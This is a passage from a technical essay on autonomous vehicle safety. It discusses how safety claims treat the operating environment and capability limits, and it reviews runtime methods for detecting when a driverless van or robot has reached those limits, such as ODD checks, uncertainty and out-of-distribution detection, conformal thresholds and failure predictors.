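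"Acceptable" must also allow for some harm, because a landslide may crush the van and a passing cyclist whatever the van does. A workable version would limit harm across all the conditions the van meets, weighting each by how often it occurs. Earthquakes would then count for little in most towns and more in San Francisco. The maker would still be making assumptions about the environment, because it would need to estimate how often each condition occurs.

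These assumptions have a different effect from an environment clause. The van keeps within its yearly limit on collisions in a year with three hours of heavy rain, but not in a year with ten. Suppose its maker planned for three hours and there are ten. If the safety claim covers only rain of up to 10 mm per hour, the heavy rain is outside it and the claim still holds. Without that clause, the claim was false and the maker is responsible for the bad estimate. The cyclist is in equal danger either way, but the maker has a reason to check its rainfall figures only if the clause is absent.

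### The monitor's own assumptions

A more theoretical objection is that self-policing seems to require an endless series of assumptions about the van's environment, although it was meant to free the van's safety from them. If the van is to police its limits, some part of it must act as a runtime monitor and check whether conditions are still within them. That monitor has limits too. A rain gauge, for example, works only if leaves have not blocked it. A second device could check the gauge, but it would also work only under certain conditions, and so on.

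Hawkins and colleagues accept most of this. They write that a system cannot recognise the boundary perfectly, so there will always be approximations and assumptions. In one example, a car's rainfall sensor controls its automatic wipers, and the car uses the switch to rapid wiping as a stand-in for the approved maximum rainfall. This is reasonable because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches that maximum, but not if dirt covers the sensor. They also concede that engineers can analyse conditions outside the boundary only if they can imagine them.

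Human drivers have the same problem. A tired driver is a poor judge of tiredness, but that is no reason to ignore it. Each extra check should reduce the remaining risk, and for a known limit the maker can estimate whether it does. Suppose it rains heavily during one in 1,000 of the van's hours and the gauge misses the rain one time in 100. The van then drives in heavy rain without detecting it for one hour in 100,000. If a camera-based check catches nine in ten of the cases that the gauge misses, this falls to one hour in a million. A fleet of 100 vans, each driving 3,000 hours a year, would spend about one hour in undetected heavy rain every three years. At some point the remaining risk falls below the limit on risk, and the maker can stop adding checks.

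That calculation assumes that the gauge and the cameras fail independently. Failures with a shared cause are a serious but limited engineering problem. If the water that floods the gauge also obscures the cameras, the second check adds almost nothing, and the fleet spends about three hours a year in undetected heavy rain.

The regress objection is much stronger for hazards nobody has thought of. The maker can test a rain gauge by pouring water on it 1,000 times and counting the misses, but it can test a monitor for unfamiliar scenes only on scenes that somebody thought of, and success on those may not carry over to others. This means that no maker can prove its van will recognise every situation beyond its abilities, though it does not show that self-policing is pointless. A definition that required such proof would exclude every autonomous vehicle.

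### Redefine safety, or add a requirement?

Even if the amended argument is right that a safety claim about an unsupervised vehicle has to address what happens outside its specified environment, that doesn't mean the definition of safety has to change. A standard could keep the old definition and add a rule about leaving that environment.

The York guidance is the best example of this approach. Hawkins and colleagues use the familiar definition of a safety case, which includes the words "in a given operating environment". But the top claim in their model argument is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, and they divide this into one claim about operation inside the specified environment and another about operation outside it. To support the second claim, the maker must show that the system detects when it is leaving the environment, then follows a strategy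 that keeps it sufficiently safe, and crosses the boundary safely in both directions. The van in the cloudburst fails because it never detected that it had left. The guidance relies on a definition of "sufficiently safe" from elsewhere, so it is compatible with a risk threshold or with constraints.

Koopman has presented definitions both with and without an environment clause. In the February 2025 slides, Koopman asked whether the definition with "a given operating environment" was broken, and what to do if nobody can fully know the environment. Four months later, *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) included "a specific operating environment" in its definition of a safety case. According to the slide, a complete safety case must also address who or what prevents misuse and who or what handles departure from that environment. The same talk ends with the constraint-based definitions,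 which have no environment clause. If a complete safety case must address departure anyway, definitions with and without the clause require much the same evidence.

Koopman and Widen would reply, as they did to people who want to stretch the old terms, that companies will choose the cheapest reading. This objection has some force against the York approach too, because the York document is only guidance and presents its argument structure as a general form that nobody has to follow. A company could quote the definition, prepare a thorough case for rain of up to 10 mm per hour, leave out the claim about conditions outside that limit, and truthfully say that it has a safety case as defined.

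The reply is weaker against a binding rule. If the law requires the van to detect that it has left its ODD and to stop safely, a company cannot escape that duty by reading "safe" narrowly. Regulators seem to prefer binding rules. The guidance accompanying the new UN rules has a passage on operation outside the ODD, and GlobalAutoRegs summarises a compromise proposal to amend it by replacing "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions".

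A company looking for the least demanding interpretation could also exploit the new definition. It could write "the van shall not hit anyone in rain of up to 10 mm per hour" and put a similar limit in each of its other constraints, which would bring back the environment clause. Koopman and Widen require the set of constraints to be "comprehensive", which ought to prevent this, but a company could interpret that word loosely too.

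The choice of definition matters most when no rule covers the situation. A rule triggered by leaving the ODD does not apply to the wardrobe, because the van is still on an approved street in dry weather. The regulator could broaden the rule to require the van to respond acceptably to any situation it cannot handle, listed or not. But that rule would no longer depend on the environment, and it would serve the same purpose as Koopman and Widen's definition.

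For a well-known limit such as rain, a binding rule is quicker to write and easier to test, as it was for lifts. For the heavy tail of rare events, it is better to start with a definition under which a maker cannot show that the van is safe without considering how it might leave its specified environment or meet something unexpected. This definition need not apply to every component. Koopman and Widen accept that ISO 26262 may keep narrower terms, and a brake supplier can hardly decide what a whole van should do in a flood.

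## Capability limits: designed, actual and current

A van can drive well outside its specified environment and badly inside it. The requirements for self-policing therefore depend on whether the van is supposed to police its designed, actual or current capability limits.

The designed limit is the edge of the ODD, which the maker writes down before the van goes into service. The actual limit is where a van in good working order stops driving acceptably, whether or not anyone has found that point. The current limit is where this van stops driving acceptably today, perhaps with worn brakes or mud on its camera.

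Suppose the ODD allows up to 10 mm of rain per hour, but a well-maintained van can cope with 14 mm in daylight.

| Situation | Designed limit | Actual limit | Current limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mm per hour at night, pedestrian in a dark coat | Inside | Beyond | Beyond |
| 12 mm per hour in daylight | Outside | Within | Within |
| 6 mm per hour in daylight, mud on the camera | Inside | Within | Beyond |
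| 20 mm per hour, the cloudburst | Outside | Beyond | Beyond |

A van that policed only its ODD would respond correctly in the cloudburst. It would stop unnecessarily in rain of 12 mm per hour, and it would keep driving in the other two cases, where doing so is dangerous.

Stopping at 12 mm per hour is still defensible, because the maker has no evidence that the van can cope at that rate. But SAE J3016, the industry's taxonomy, lets a system operate briefly outside its ODD after a rapid change such as bad weather or obscured lane lines, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026).

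The term "ODD" blurs the designed limit with the actual one. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines it as the conditions in which a system is "specifically designed and engineered to operate safely", which combines the designers' intention with a fact about performance. Brettin and colleagues describe the resulting puzzle of whether an automated car is inside its ODD at roadworks if it needs a remote driver to get through them. Using separate terms solves this, because the roadworks may be inside the designed limit but beyond the actual one.

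Machine learning widens the gap between the two. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the ODD's boundaries don't always match the boundaries in the data that matter to a learned component. The van's ODD specifies rain in millimetres per hour, but its vision software works on images. A rain gauge gives the same reading for a shower of 8 mm per hour at noon as for one against a low sun, but the camera images are very different.

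The current limit depends on the vehicle as well as its surroundings. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) divides an autonomous system's environment into the World, such as roads and weather, and the Self, which is its hardware, software and knowledge. An ODD mostly describes the World, but worn brakes, which belong to the Self, can have the same effect as heavy rain. If they cut the van's braking in permitted rain from 5 m/s² to 4, it needs 12.5 metres instead of 10 to stop from 36 km/h, the same as in the cloudburst with good brakes. At 32 km/h it could stop within 10 metres again, so the current limit also depends on how the van drives.

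### What a system can know about its limits

A limit is easiest to police when the maker knows where it lies and the van can measure how close it is, as with rainfall. Measurements contain errors, however, and a warning given only at the limit may come too late. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) treats each reading as the true value plus random noise and forecasts the readings several steps ahead. The system issues a warning when the probability of leaving the ODD passes one threshold, and a critical warning when it passes a higher one. A van could use such a forecast to start looking for a parking place while the rain was still below the limit, at 7 mm per hour. For such limits, a regulator can require detection within a set time and test this by spraying the van with water.

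Other limits are known but impossible to observe on board. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba et al., 2026) gives the example of a pedestrian on a crossing. Safety engineers would like the vehicle to monitor its probability of missing the pedestrian, but it cannot measure this directly because it has no record of the people it failed to detect. Engineers have to use proxies, such as the perception software's uncertainty, the time of day, the weather and the vehicle's speed.

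Proxies can be unreliable. VTTI's *sensor degradation detection algorithm for automated driving systems*, a project at a Virginia transport institute, reached 70% accuracy, which its developers considered too low for use in vehicles. A duty of self-policing should therefore require the maker to show how often the proxy looks normal when the van is past its limit, and to set the threshold cautiously enough to allow for those cases.

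Some limits are still unknown. Until someone discovers that the vision software overlooks construction workers in yellow, nothing in the van represents that limit, so a rule requiring the van to report it would be pointless.

The maker should still have a duty. If the law excused every limit that a van could not represent, a company could reduce its obligations by fitting fewer sensors. A better rule would require the van to police every limit that its maker could reasonably have enabled it to detect. The maker would answer for the other limits under a constraint on total harm, which counts collisions whatever their cause. This would give the maker a reason to use precautions that work without identifying the hazard, such as lower speeds, wider margins and a general check for unfamiliar scenes.

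Limits can also move from one group to another. Once a van fails to detect a worker in yellow and an engineer studies the recording, the limit becomes known, and the maker can retrain the software or keep the fleet away from roadworks.

### Skill and ability graphs

To police a current limit, software needs a description of what the vehicle can do at the moment. In *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles*, Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany derive one from the driving task. They define a skill as an activity the system must carry out to meet its goals, and an ability as how well it can carry out that activity, given its internal state and the situation. A skill graph is a diagram that links each skill to the skills it depends on.

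Their example is a driverless vehicle that follows road workers along a motorway's hard shoulder at up to 10 km/h, to shield them from traffic. The method works in four steps:

1. A hazard analysis produces a safety goal, to keep a safe distance from the lane marking beside the traffic.
2. Engineers turn the goal into a requirement for the skill "follow hard shoulder": stay at least 0.28 metres from the marking.
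3. They translate this into a requirement for a lower skill, lateral control: the steering may overshoot by no more than 0.28 metres.
4. On the road, software compares the actual error with 0.28 metres and checks how uncertain the estimated position of the marking is. These measurements turn the skill graph into an ability graph, in which poor performance at a lower level reduces the rating of everything that depends on it.

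Combining the ratings is difficult. Suppose the van's ability to stop for pedestrians depends on detection, which scores 0.2 out of 1, and braking, which scores 1. The van can't stop for a pedestrian it doesn't detect, so the lower score of 0.2 is a more sensible rating than the average of 0.6. But taking the lower score would be too pessimistic for two cameras that can replace each other. Nolte and colleagues combine measurements using weights, and concede that finding meaningful weights is still a research problem.

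Building the graphs by hand also leads to mistakes, especially when the ODD changes. In *A Knowledge-based Approach for the Automatic Construction of Skill Graphs*, Jatzkowski, Menzel and colleagues (2021) generate them from a database of expert knowledge, so that the graphs update automatically when the ODD changes. According to *How to Drive* (2024), the available graphs were also incomplete, as none contained all the abilities a vehicle needs on public roads.

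An ability rating is useful only if it changes what the vehicle does. Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, express this with sets:

admissible actions = actions the surroundings allow ∩ actions the vehicle's own condition allows

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in both sets. In a hypothetical example, two automated cars both need to go straight on at a junction. One has lost its view to the rear. It should not brake hard, because another car may be close behind, but it is still within its current limit for this task and can cross. The other is past its current limit because it cannot see the arm of the junction to its left, so its only admissible action is to stop.

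*Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (Reuter, Schubert and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same university, estimates part of the second set while the vehicle is driving. The researchers simulated 33,300 runs of a research vehicle whose four wheels steer, drive and brake independently, combining 222 stretches of a real ring road, 15 manoeuvres and ten conditions of the steering and drive, from healthy to failed. They then trained a neural network to predict how far the vehicle would stray sideways from its planned path. In an average lane, the vehicle has 0.675 metres to spare on each side. If the predicted range of deviation for a lane change exceeds that, the planner can choose a gentler manoeuvre or stop.

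The predicted ranges are statistically guaranteed to contain the true deviation in a set share of cases. An overall guarantee can be met even if the ranges are often wrong for severe faults, where accuracy matters most. If 90% of cases involve mild faults and the ranges are right in 99% of those, they need to be right in only 59% of the severe cases to reach 95% overall. Reuter and colleagues therefore require the guarantee to hold separately within groups of cases. The guarantee still depends on the faults on the road resembling those in the simulation.

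### A domain that shrinks with the vehicle's abilities

Another approach keeps the ODD but lets it change during a trip. In *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* (2018), Ian Colwell of the University of Waterloo proposed adjusting a stored version of the ODD to match what the system can still do. The resulting restricted operational domain is the part of the ODD that remains usable after a component degrades.

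In the version Colwell published with colleagues, health monitors first report the state of the components. A manager program then works out which restrictions follow, and a monitor checks whether the vehicle is inside the restricted domain. If it is not, a supervisor program selects a response, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

Suppose a fault cuts the range at which the van detects obstacles from 40 metres to 12. With a response time of half a second and braking at 5 m/s², the distance it needs to stop from speed *v* is

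0.5*v* + *v*² ÷ 10

At 50 km/h this is about 26 metres, which was acceptable before the fault but is now more than twice the detection range. At 30 km/h it is about 11 metres. The restricted domain could therefore exclude the town's 50 km/h roads and keep its 30 km/h streets. If the van is on a faster road when the fault occurs, it is immediately outside the restricted domain and has to respond, even though neither the road nor the weather has changed.

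This addresses the current limit directly, but it depends on the health monitors detecting the fault and on engineers having worked out what each fault implies. Nolte and colleagues note that the published design left for future work how the restrictions would feed into the driving software's ordinary decisions.

*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) argues that "working" and "not working" are too crude as categories for a vehicle after a fault, because continuing a trip in a degraded state takes more remaining capability than reaching a minimal risk condition. A van with one failed camera might be able to pull over but not to finish its deliveries.

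Brettin and colleagues use that smaller capability to set the boundary of the ODD. They consider a vehicle that a remote operator is guiding through roadworks when the connection fails. The automation cannot drive there, so it may be unable to stop safely there either. Under their proposal, the vehicle may operate only where a dedicated on-board system can bring it to an adequate minimal risk condition without relying on the connection. This would rule out some places that a vehicle can get through with help. It would also prevent a company from extending an ODD simply by hiring remote drivers.

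### Learning where to act alone

Both methods start from engineers' knowledge of the vehicle. In competence-aware planning, a robot instead learns from people where it can act alone. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a system with four levels of autonomy. At level 0 a human performs the action. At level 1 the robot asks for approval before acting, at level 2 it acts while a human watches, and at level 3 it acts alone.

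An "autonomy profile" lists the levels of autonomy allowed for each action in each situation. The robot plans the most efficient way to reach its goal, taking into account the human help it would need, and may never use a level that the profile forbids. It records each approval, refusal and intervention, and uses them to predict how people will respond next time. If a higher level looks worthwhile, the robot must get a human's permission before trying it.

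In one simulation, a robot delivered parcels on a campus with road crossings and coloured doors. The colours meant different things in different buildings, and the robot had no information about what they meant. At first it asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions. By the 150th delivery it no longer asked for approval, and it handled 87.5% of actions alone and left the other 12.5% to a human. This took about 275 pieces of feedback.

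The method can cope with some limits that the robot cannot represent. Basich and colleagues imagine a robot that can push doors open but cannot pull them, and whose software does not distinguish between the two. The human's approvals look random to the robot, so it may settle on a low level of autonomy for all doors, which is inefficient but safe. However, this works only because the human knows the limit, and the system defines competence partly by what that human will allow. If the human overestimates the robot, the profile will allow more autonomy than the robot can handle.

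For the delivery van, the method would be most useful before launch, while safety drivers are still on board. It is less suited to current limits, because its convergence depends on the robot's underlying capabilities staying the same. A van that had learned to handle a crossing alone with a clean camera would still be allowed to do so with a muddy one, unless its learning had taken the camera's condition into account.

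### Diagnosis, confidence reports and action filters

Fault diagnosis checks whether components work as they should. It would detect a failed camera, but not a working camera that cannot pick out a dark coat at night. It may also raise an alarm about a fault that does not affect the current task. Schubert and colleagues recommend working both upwards from known faults and downwards from what the whole vehicle must achieve. They cite the robotaxi company Zoox, which has a "robot monitor" to assess the vehicle's overall health, but they know of no company that has published how it decides what to measure.

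Reporting limits or confidence to a user is also different from self-policing. ASAM, a standards organisation for vehicle development, recommends telling users what a system can and cannot do, to prevent misuse. This helps a person decide whether to switch on a motorway feature, but the delivery van has nobody on board to make such a decision. If its software logs 40% confidence that the road is clear and keeps driving, it is not policing its limits, even though it has reported the problem.

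An action filter does intervene, but only against one action at a time. It checks each proposed manoeuvre against a model and blocks those the model predicts to be unsafe. In the cloudburst, a filter might stop the van from overtaking but still let it keep driving straight ahead through rain it should not be driving in. Self-policing would require the van to detect that it should no longer be making the trip, and to get off the road.

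## How a system can detect that it has reached a limit

Before the van can stop for a cloudburst, it has to detect that it should. Koopman and Widen consider this harder than making the stop, which is also complicated. Some detection methods work only for limits that engineers have written down, while others need only examples of normal or failed operation and can, in principle, detect limits nobody has described.

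### Checking the written limits

The simplest monitor compares measurements with the ODD. For the van, the rule might be:

raise an alarm if the van is off its map, OR rain > 10 mm per hour, OR speed > 50 km/h, OR daylight is below a set level

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes a monitor for software that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. The monitor checks whether six values are within set ranges, including the distance to the runway (0.08 to 3 nautical miles) and the aircraft's roll (at most 10 degrees either way). Because these rules are explicit, engineers can verify them and authorities can certify them.

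That monitor covers only part of its ODD. The ODD also requires clear daylight without fog or rain, but the researchers' data did not include the weather, so the monitor could not check it. Adding artificial fog to the test images did not change the aircraft's position or roll, so the monitor could not detect the fog.

Some conditions are categories rather than numbers, so the vehicle has to classify them before it can compare them with its limits. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out a safety argument for automated trucks that leave their ODD. The trucks' makers must show that a truck correctly identifies the road type and the snowfall, and that it correctly compares them with what the ODD permits. If the truck mistakes heavy snow for light snow, it may get the wrong answer even when the comparison works correctly.

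Direct checks would catch the cloudburst. They would miss the two people carrying a wardrobe, because no rule mentions them.

### Checking the sensors against expectations and each other

Sensor-health checks require engineers to foresee how equipment fails, but not what the van will meet on the road. Some are very simple, such as checking that the camera keeps delivering new images. Others compare a reading with a prediction:

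residual = |measured value − predicted value|

A system can raise an alarm if the residual, the difference between a measured value and the value expected from other sensors, stays above a threshold. For example, if a van's wheels are turning at a rate that implies 10 m/s while satellite positioning gives 7 m/s, either a sensor is faulty or the wheels are slipping. Software can detect mud on a camera by looking for patches of the image that stay the same while the van moves. A second, independent channel can reveal a pedestrian whom a working camera misses. Suppose the camera software misses one pedestrian in 100, and so does a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. If their misses are independent, both miss only one pedestrian in 10,000. When only one of them misses a pedestrian, the two channels disagree, and the van can treat the disagreement as an alarm. But if the lidar misses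 one in five of the pedestrians that the camera misses, perhaps because heavy rain affects both, then both miss one pedestrian in 500, which is 20 times as many.

A robot can also compare its current plan with its previous one. Many robots plan a sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, measure the inconsistency as

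*c* = (1/*M*) × Σ ‖old plan's action − new plan's action‖

where the sum covers the *M* actions that they compare and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two actions. A high value suggests that the robot keeps changing its mind, so to speak. But a stuck robot can make very consistent plans. A monitor called Sentinel, described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), therefore adds a model that interprets video and assesses whether the robot is making progress. A van that has failed to detect a pedestrian may also have a perfectly consistent plan, which is to drive straight on.

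### Measuring the model's uncertainty

A model that classifies images gives each possible label a score, *z*, and usually converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

*pᵢ* = e^(*zᵢ*) ÷ (e^(*z*₁) + e^(*z*₂) + …)

A classifier can convert its scores for the possible answers into shares that add up to 1. The largest share serves as the model's confidence, and a monitor can reject any answer whose confidence is below a threshold such as 0.7. If "pedestrian", "sign" and "empty road" score 2, 1 and 0, the confidence in "pedestrian" is 0.67, so the monitor rejects the answer.

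This confidence measure works badly when every score is low. Scores of −5, −10 and −10 mean that the image doesn't fit any label well, yet the first label gets a confidence of 0.99. The "energy" score avoids this by using the logarithm of the sum in the denominator, which is 2.4 in the earlier example and −5.0 in this one. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) compared it with five other monitors.

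Object detectors have a more basic problem, because they give confidence scores only to the boxes they draw around objects they find. A pedestrian they miss may have no box and therefore no score. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) used a lidar detector's confidence to predict whether it had missed an object, and the predictions were worse than chance. They think this was because scenes with a missed object tend to contain more objects, and so have a higher maximum confidence score.

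An ensemble is a group of models that engineers train separately for the same task. Its disagreement about a label is the variance of the members' answers:

disagreement = (1/*M*) × Σ (*pₘ* − *p̄*)²

Here *pₘ* is one model's confidence and *p̄* is the average. If five models put the chance that a shape is a pedestrian at 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.6, they disagree, and the van has good reason to slow down. If all five put it at 0.02, there is no disagreement, even if the shape is a pedestrian. Models trained on the same data can easily share a mistake. Ensembles also take a lot of computation to run, which is partly why Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) left them out of the robot tests in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*

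### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection compares an input with the training data. The runway study used a simple version that checks four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, pixel variation and number of edges. The monitor rejects an image if any property is more extreme than a cut-off taken from the training images. If each check rejects 1% of ordinary images and the checks are independent, together they reject 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. Such checks can catch fog or glare, but an image of an unfamiliar object in ordinary light will probably pass.

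More sophisticated detectors use the model's internal features, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. One measure is the Mahalanobis distance, *D*:

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

where *x* holds the new image's features, *μ* holds their averages in training, and *Σ* describes how they vary together. With a single feature, *D* is just the number of standard deviations from the average. A "box" monitor is cruder. It stores the lowest and highest value of each feature in training and rejects anything outside that range.

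A few unusual training images can enlarge the box. Guérin and colleagues found that leaving out images the model had misclassified raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

A learned detector also needs its own assurance. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes neural detectors from its method because they would need separate training and another operational design domain (ODD).

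### The worker in yellow

Detection can fail completely when something was too rare in the training data, as in Koopman and Widen's example of construction workers in yellow. If one of them is standing in the road directing traffic, the van's software may not recognise what the worker is doing, or even that the worker is a person.

The van's monitors may not detect the error, because the gap in the training data that causes it also removes the signal that would reveal it. The street is on the map, the weather is dry and the camera is clean. Training did little to make the model distinguish people in yellow from, say, yellow barriers, so the worker's internal features may be close to those of a barrier. A detector that uses those features will then measure a short distance to familiar data. The model may also be confident in its output, and the members of an ensemble trained on the same images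 may all agree.

A lidar is the most likely to help, because it can measure a person-sized shape whatever its colour. That might stop the van from hitting the worker, but it wouldn't help the van interpret the worker's gestures. Koopman and Widen's other example, the yellow tape around an emergency scene, is harder. Camera and lidar could agree, correctly, that the tape is a flimsy strip of plastic that poses no risk of a damaging collision. The van would then drive through it, because neither channel represents that tape means "keep out".

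One line of research examines the internal features behind a model's answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) deals with images that look valid and produce a confident answer, even though the features the model normally relies on are absent. In these cases, a monitor discards the answer. This may work well for a landing system, which should always produce an estimate, but it is less useful when the van fails to detect a worker, because there is no answer to discard.

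### When can a machine learn to detect novelty?

The yellow-clothing problem has a mathematical counterpart. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extending a paper they published in 2022, ask whether an algorithm can learn to detect novel data when it has seen only familiar data. They call the task learnable, for a given set of possible situations, if some algorithm satisfies

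E[*R*(*A*(*S*)) − best achievable *R*] ≤ *ε*(*n*), with *ε*(*n*) → 0

in every one of those situations. *A*(*S*) is the detector that algorithm *A* produces from a training set *S* of *n* examples, and *R* is its average loss on a mixture of familiar and novel data. In plain terms, more data must bring the detector arbitrarily close to the best one available, whatever the novel data turn out to be.

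The first negative result concerns overlap between familiar and novel inputs. Suppose the same blurry yellow shape could be a barrier, which is familiar, or a worker, who is novel. The detector should accept the shape as familiar if it is almost never a worker, and reject it if it usually is. But the training data contain no workers, so they are identical in both situations, no matter how many barriers they include. An algorithm that learns the right response for one situation will therefore get the other wrong.

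Detection can remain unlearnable even after the overlap is removed. Fang and colleagues prove that, for standard fully connected neural networks, detection is learnable across all non-overlapping situations only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10²⁴¹ possible greyscale images of just 10 × 10 pixels with 256 shades. A guarantee that holds as the data grow without limit therefore gives little assurance about a detector trained on the data a van maker can collect.

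One positive result of the theory is that detection is learnable for images when the novel ones differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, and that different settings need different algorithms.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They distinguish uniform learnability, which requires one rate of improvement to hold for every situation, from non-uniform learnability, which allows the amount of data needed to depend on the situation. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement. This is only partly reassuring for a van maker, because enough data may exist in principle, but the maker may not know which situation it is in and therefore how much data is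 enough.

### Novelty is not the same as error

Even a perfect novelty detector would leave some errors undetected. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

scope of *f* = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = the true answer for *x*}

A safety monitor should reject inputs that the model would get wrong. A novelty detector instead rejects inputs outside the training distribution. It may therefore reject a new input that the model would have handled correctly, which makes the system less available, or accept a familiar input that the model gets wrong, which is dangerous.

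"Novel" is also hard to define. In one example, an image classifier is right 94% of the time on ordinary photographs. Doubling the brightness reduces this to 80%, and quadrupling it reduces it to 38%. If a monitor rejects every photograph at double brightness as novel, four out of five of those rejections are unnecessary.

One study simulated a perfect novelty detector to measure how many of a model's errors it would miss. The study covered 54 scenarios, combining two network designs with 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Every error the detector missed was on an image that counted as familiar. When the unfamiliar images showed entirely new kinds of object, it missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most scenarios. It did worse when they were altered versions of familiar images, either blurred and brightened or manipulated to fool the network.

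Developers should test monitors against the model's actual errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts this standard, under which a good monitor rejects the model's wrong answers and accepts its right ones, regardless of how familiar the input is. If an autonomous van failed to detect a pedestrian in a dark coat and its monitor raised no alarm, that would count against the monitor even if the training data included many dark coats.

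### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Most of these monitors produce a score, and someone must decide how high it has to be to trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from data. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Choose *α*, the acceptable rate of false alarms, such as 5% of successful trips.
2. Record the monitor's highest score on each of *n* successful trips that were not used to train it.
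3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

With 99 trips and *α* = 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. A new successful trip is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. This holds for any model and any kind of score.

The guarantee requires the trips to be exchangeable, meaning that the new trip could swap places with any of the 99 without changing the probabilities. A trip in the first snow of winter is not exchangeable with 99 summer trips. The guarantee also covers only false alarms. A monitor that produced random numbers would satisfy it but catch only about 5% of failures.

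Xu and colleagues applied a version with a threshold that changes during the task to robots that had learned by imitation. Their best monitors, trained and calibrated only on successful runs, averaged a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. The researchers then changed the conditions, for example by giving a towel-folding robot a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it. With thresholds from ordinary runs, most monitors performed worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones.

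One remedy is to include altered conditions in the calibration data. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train a failure detector and set its threshold. On a physical robot arm, the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.41 to 0.54 for one control model and from 0.75 to 0.81 for another. But because most runs failed, raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73 and 0.77, so the method beat constant alarms only for the second model. It also requires engineers to foresee roughly how conditions will change.

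### Learning to predict failure

If engineers have recordings of failures, they can train a model to predict them. At each moment *t*, the predictor takes the control model's internal state, *hₜ*, and estimates the probability of failure:

*pₜ* = *f*(*hₜ*), with an alarm if *pₜ* ≥ *bₜ*

where *bₜ* is a threshold, often from conformal prediction.

The usual way to train a failure predictor is to label every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the beginning, when the robot was still doing well. Ma and colleagues instead had people mark when the failure began. To save labour, they first trained the predictor on automatically detected signs of trouble, such as inconsistent plans and frozen movements, and then labelled only the runs where its predictions were most uncertain.

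Tests of the alarm covered 500 simulated runs for each of three control models. For one model, the alarm scored a failing moment in an unfamiliar task higher than a normal moment about 90% of the time, compared with 77% for an earlier predictor of the same type and 50% for chance. At its most accurate setting, the alarm came slightly before the average start of the failure. For another model, the figure was only 63% to 67%, no better than the earlier method. That model produces one action at a time, so the alarm has no overlapping plans to compare.

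A failure predictor doesn't need a description of the limit, and it can use patterns that no engineer would think to write down. But it can detect a new kind of failure only if the model's internal state resembles its state during a previous failure. When the van makes an overconfident mistake about a worker in yellow, the model's internal state may resemble its state during successful driving.

### How monitors perform in trials

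Yatbaz and colleagues used 150 recorded drives of 20 seconds each to test a monitor for the lidar detector mentioned earlier. The monitor summarised the detector's internal activity over four successive frames, covering 1.5 seconds. They counted a frame as a failure if the detector missed any road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. The detector failed in 15% of frames.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robot arms under two control models. One of their monitors raised an alarm when the arm had gone too long without moving more than a centimetre between checks. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tests an independent last-resort brake for obstacles that enter a vehicle's path too suddenly for its main sensors to process.

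| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yatbaz and colleagues, sensitive setting | 95% | 75.9% of good frames | Same frame |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, less sensitive | 80% | 50.2% of good frames | Same frame |
| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, first control model | 87.9% | 7.25% of successful runs | Step 133 of 220, on average |
| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, second control model | 51.9% | 7.04% of successful runs | Step 129 of 220, on average |
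| *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, crossing traffic | 75.8% of avoidable collisions | 1.12% of trials without a collision | 0.35 seconds before impact, on average |

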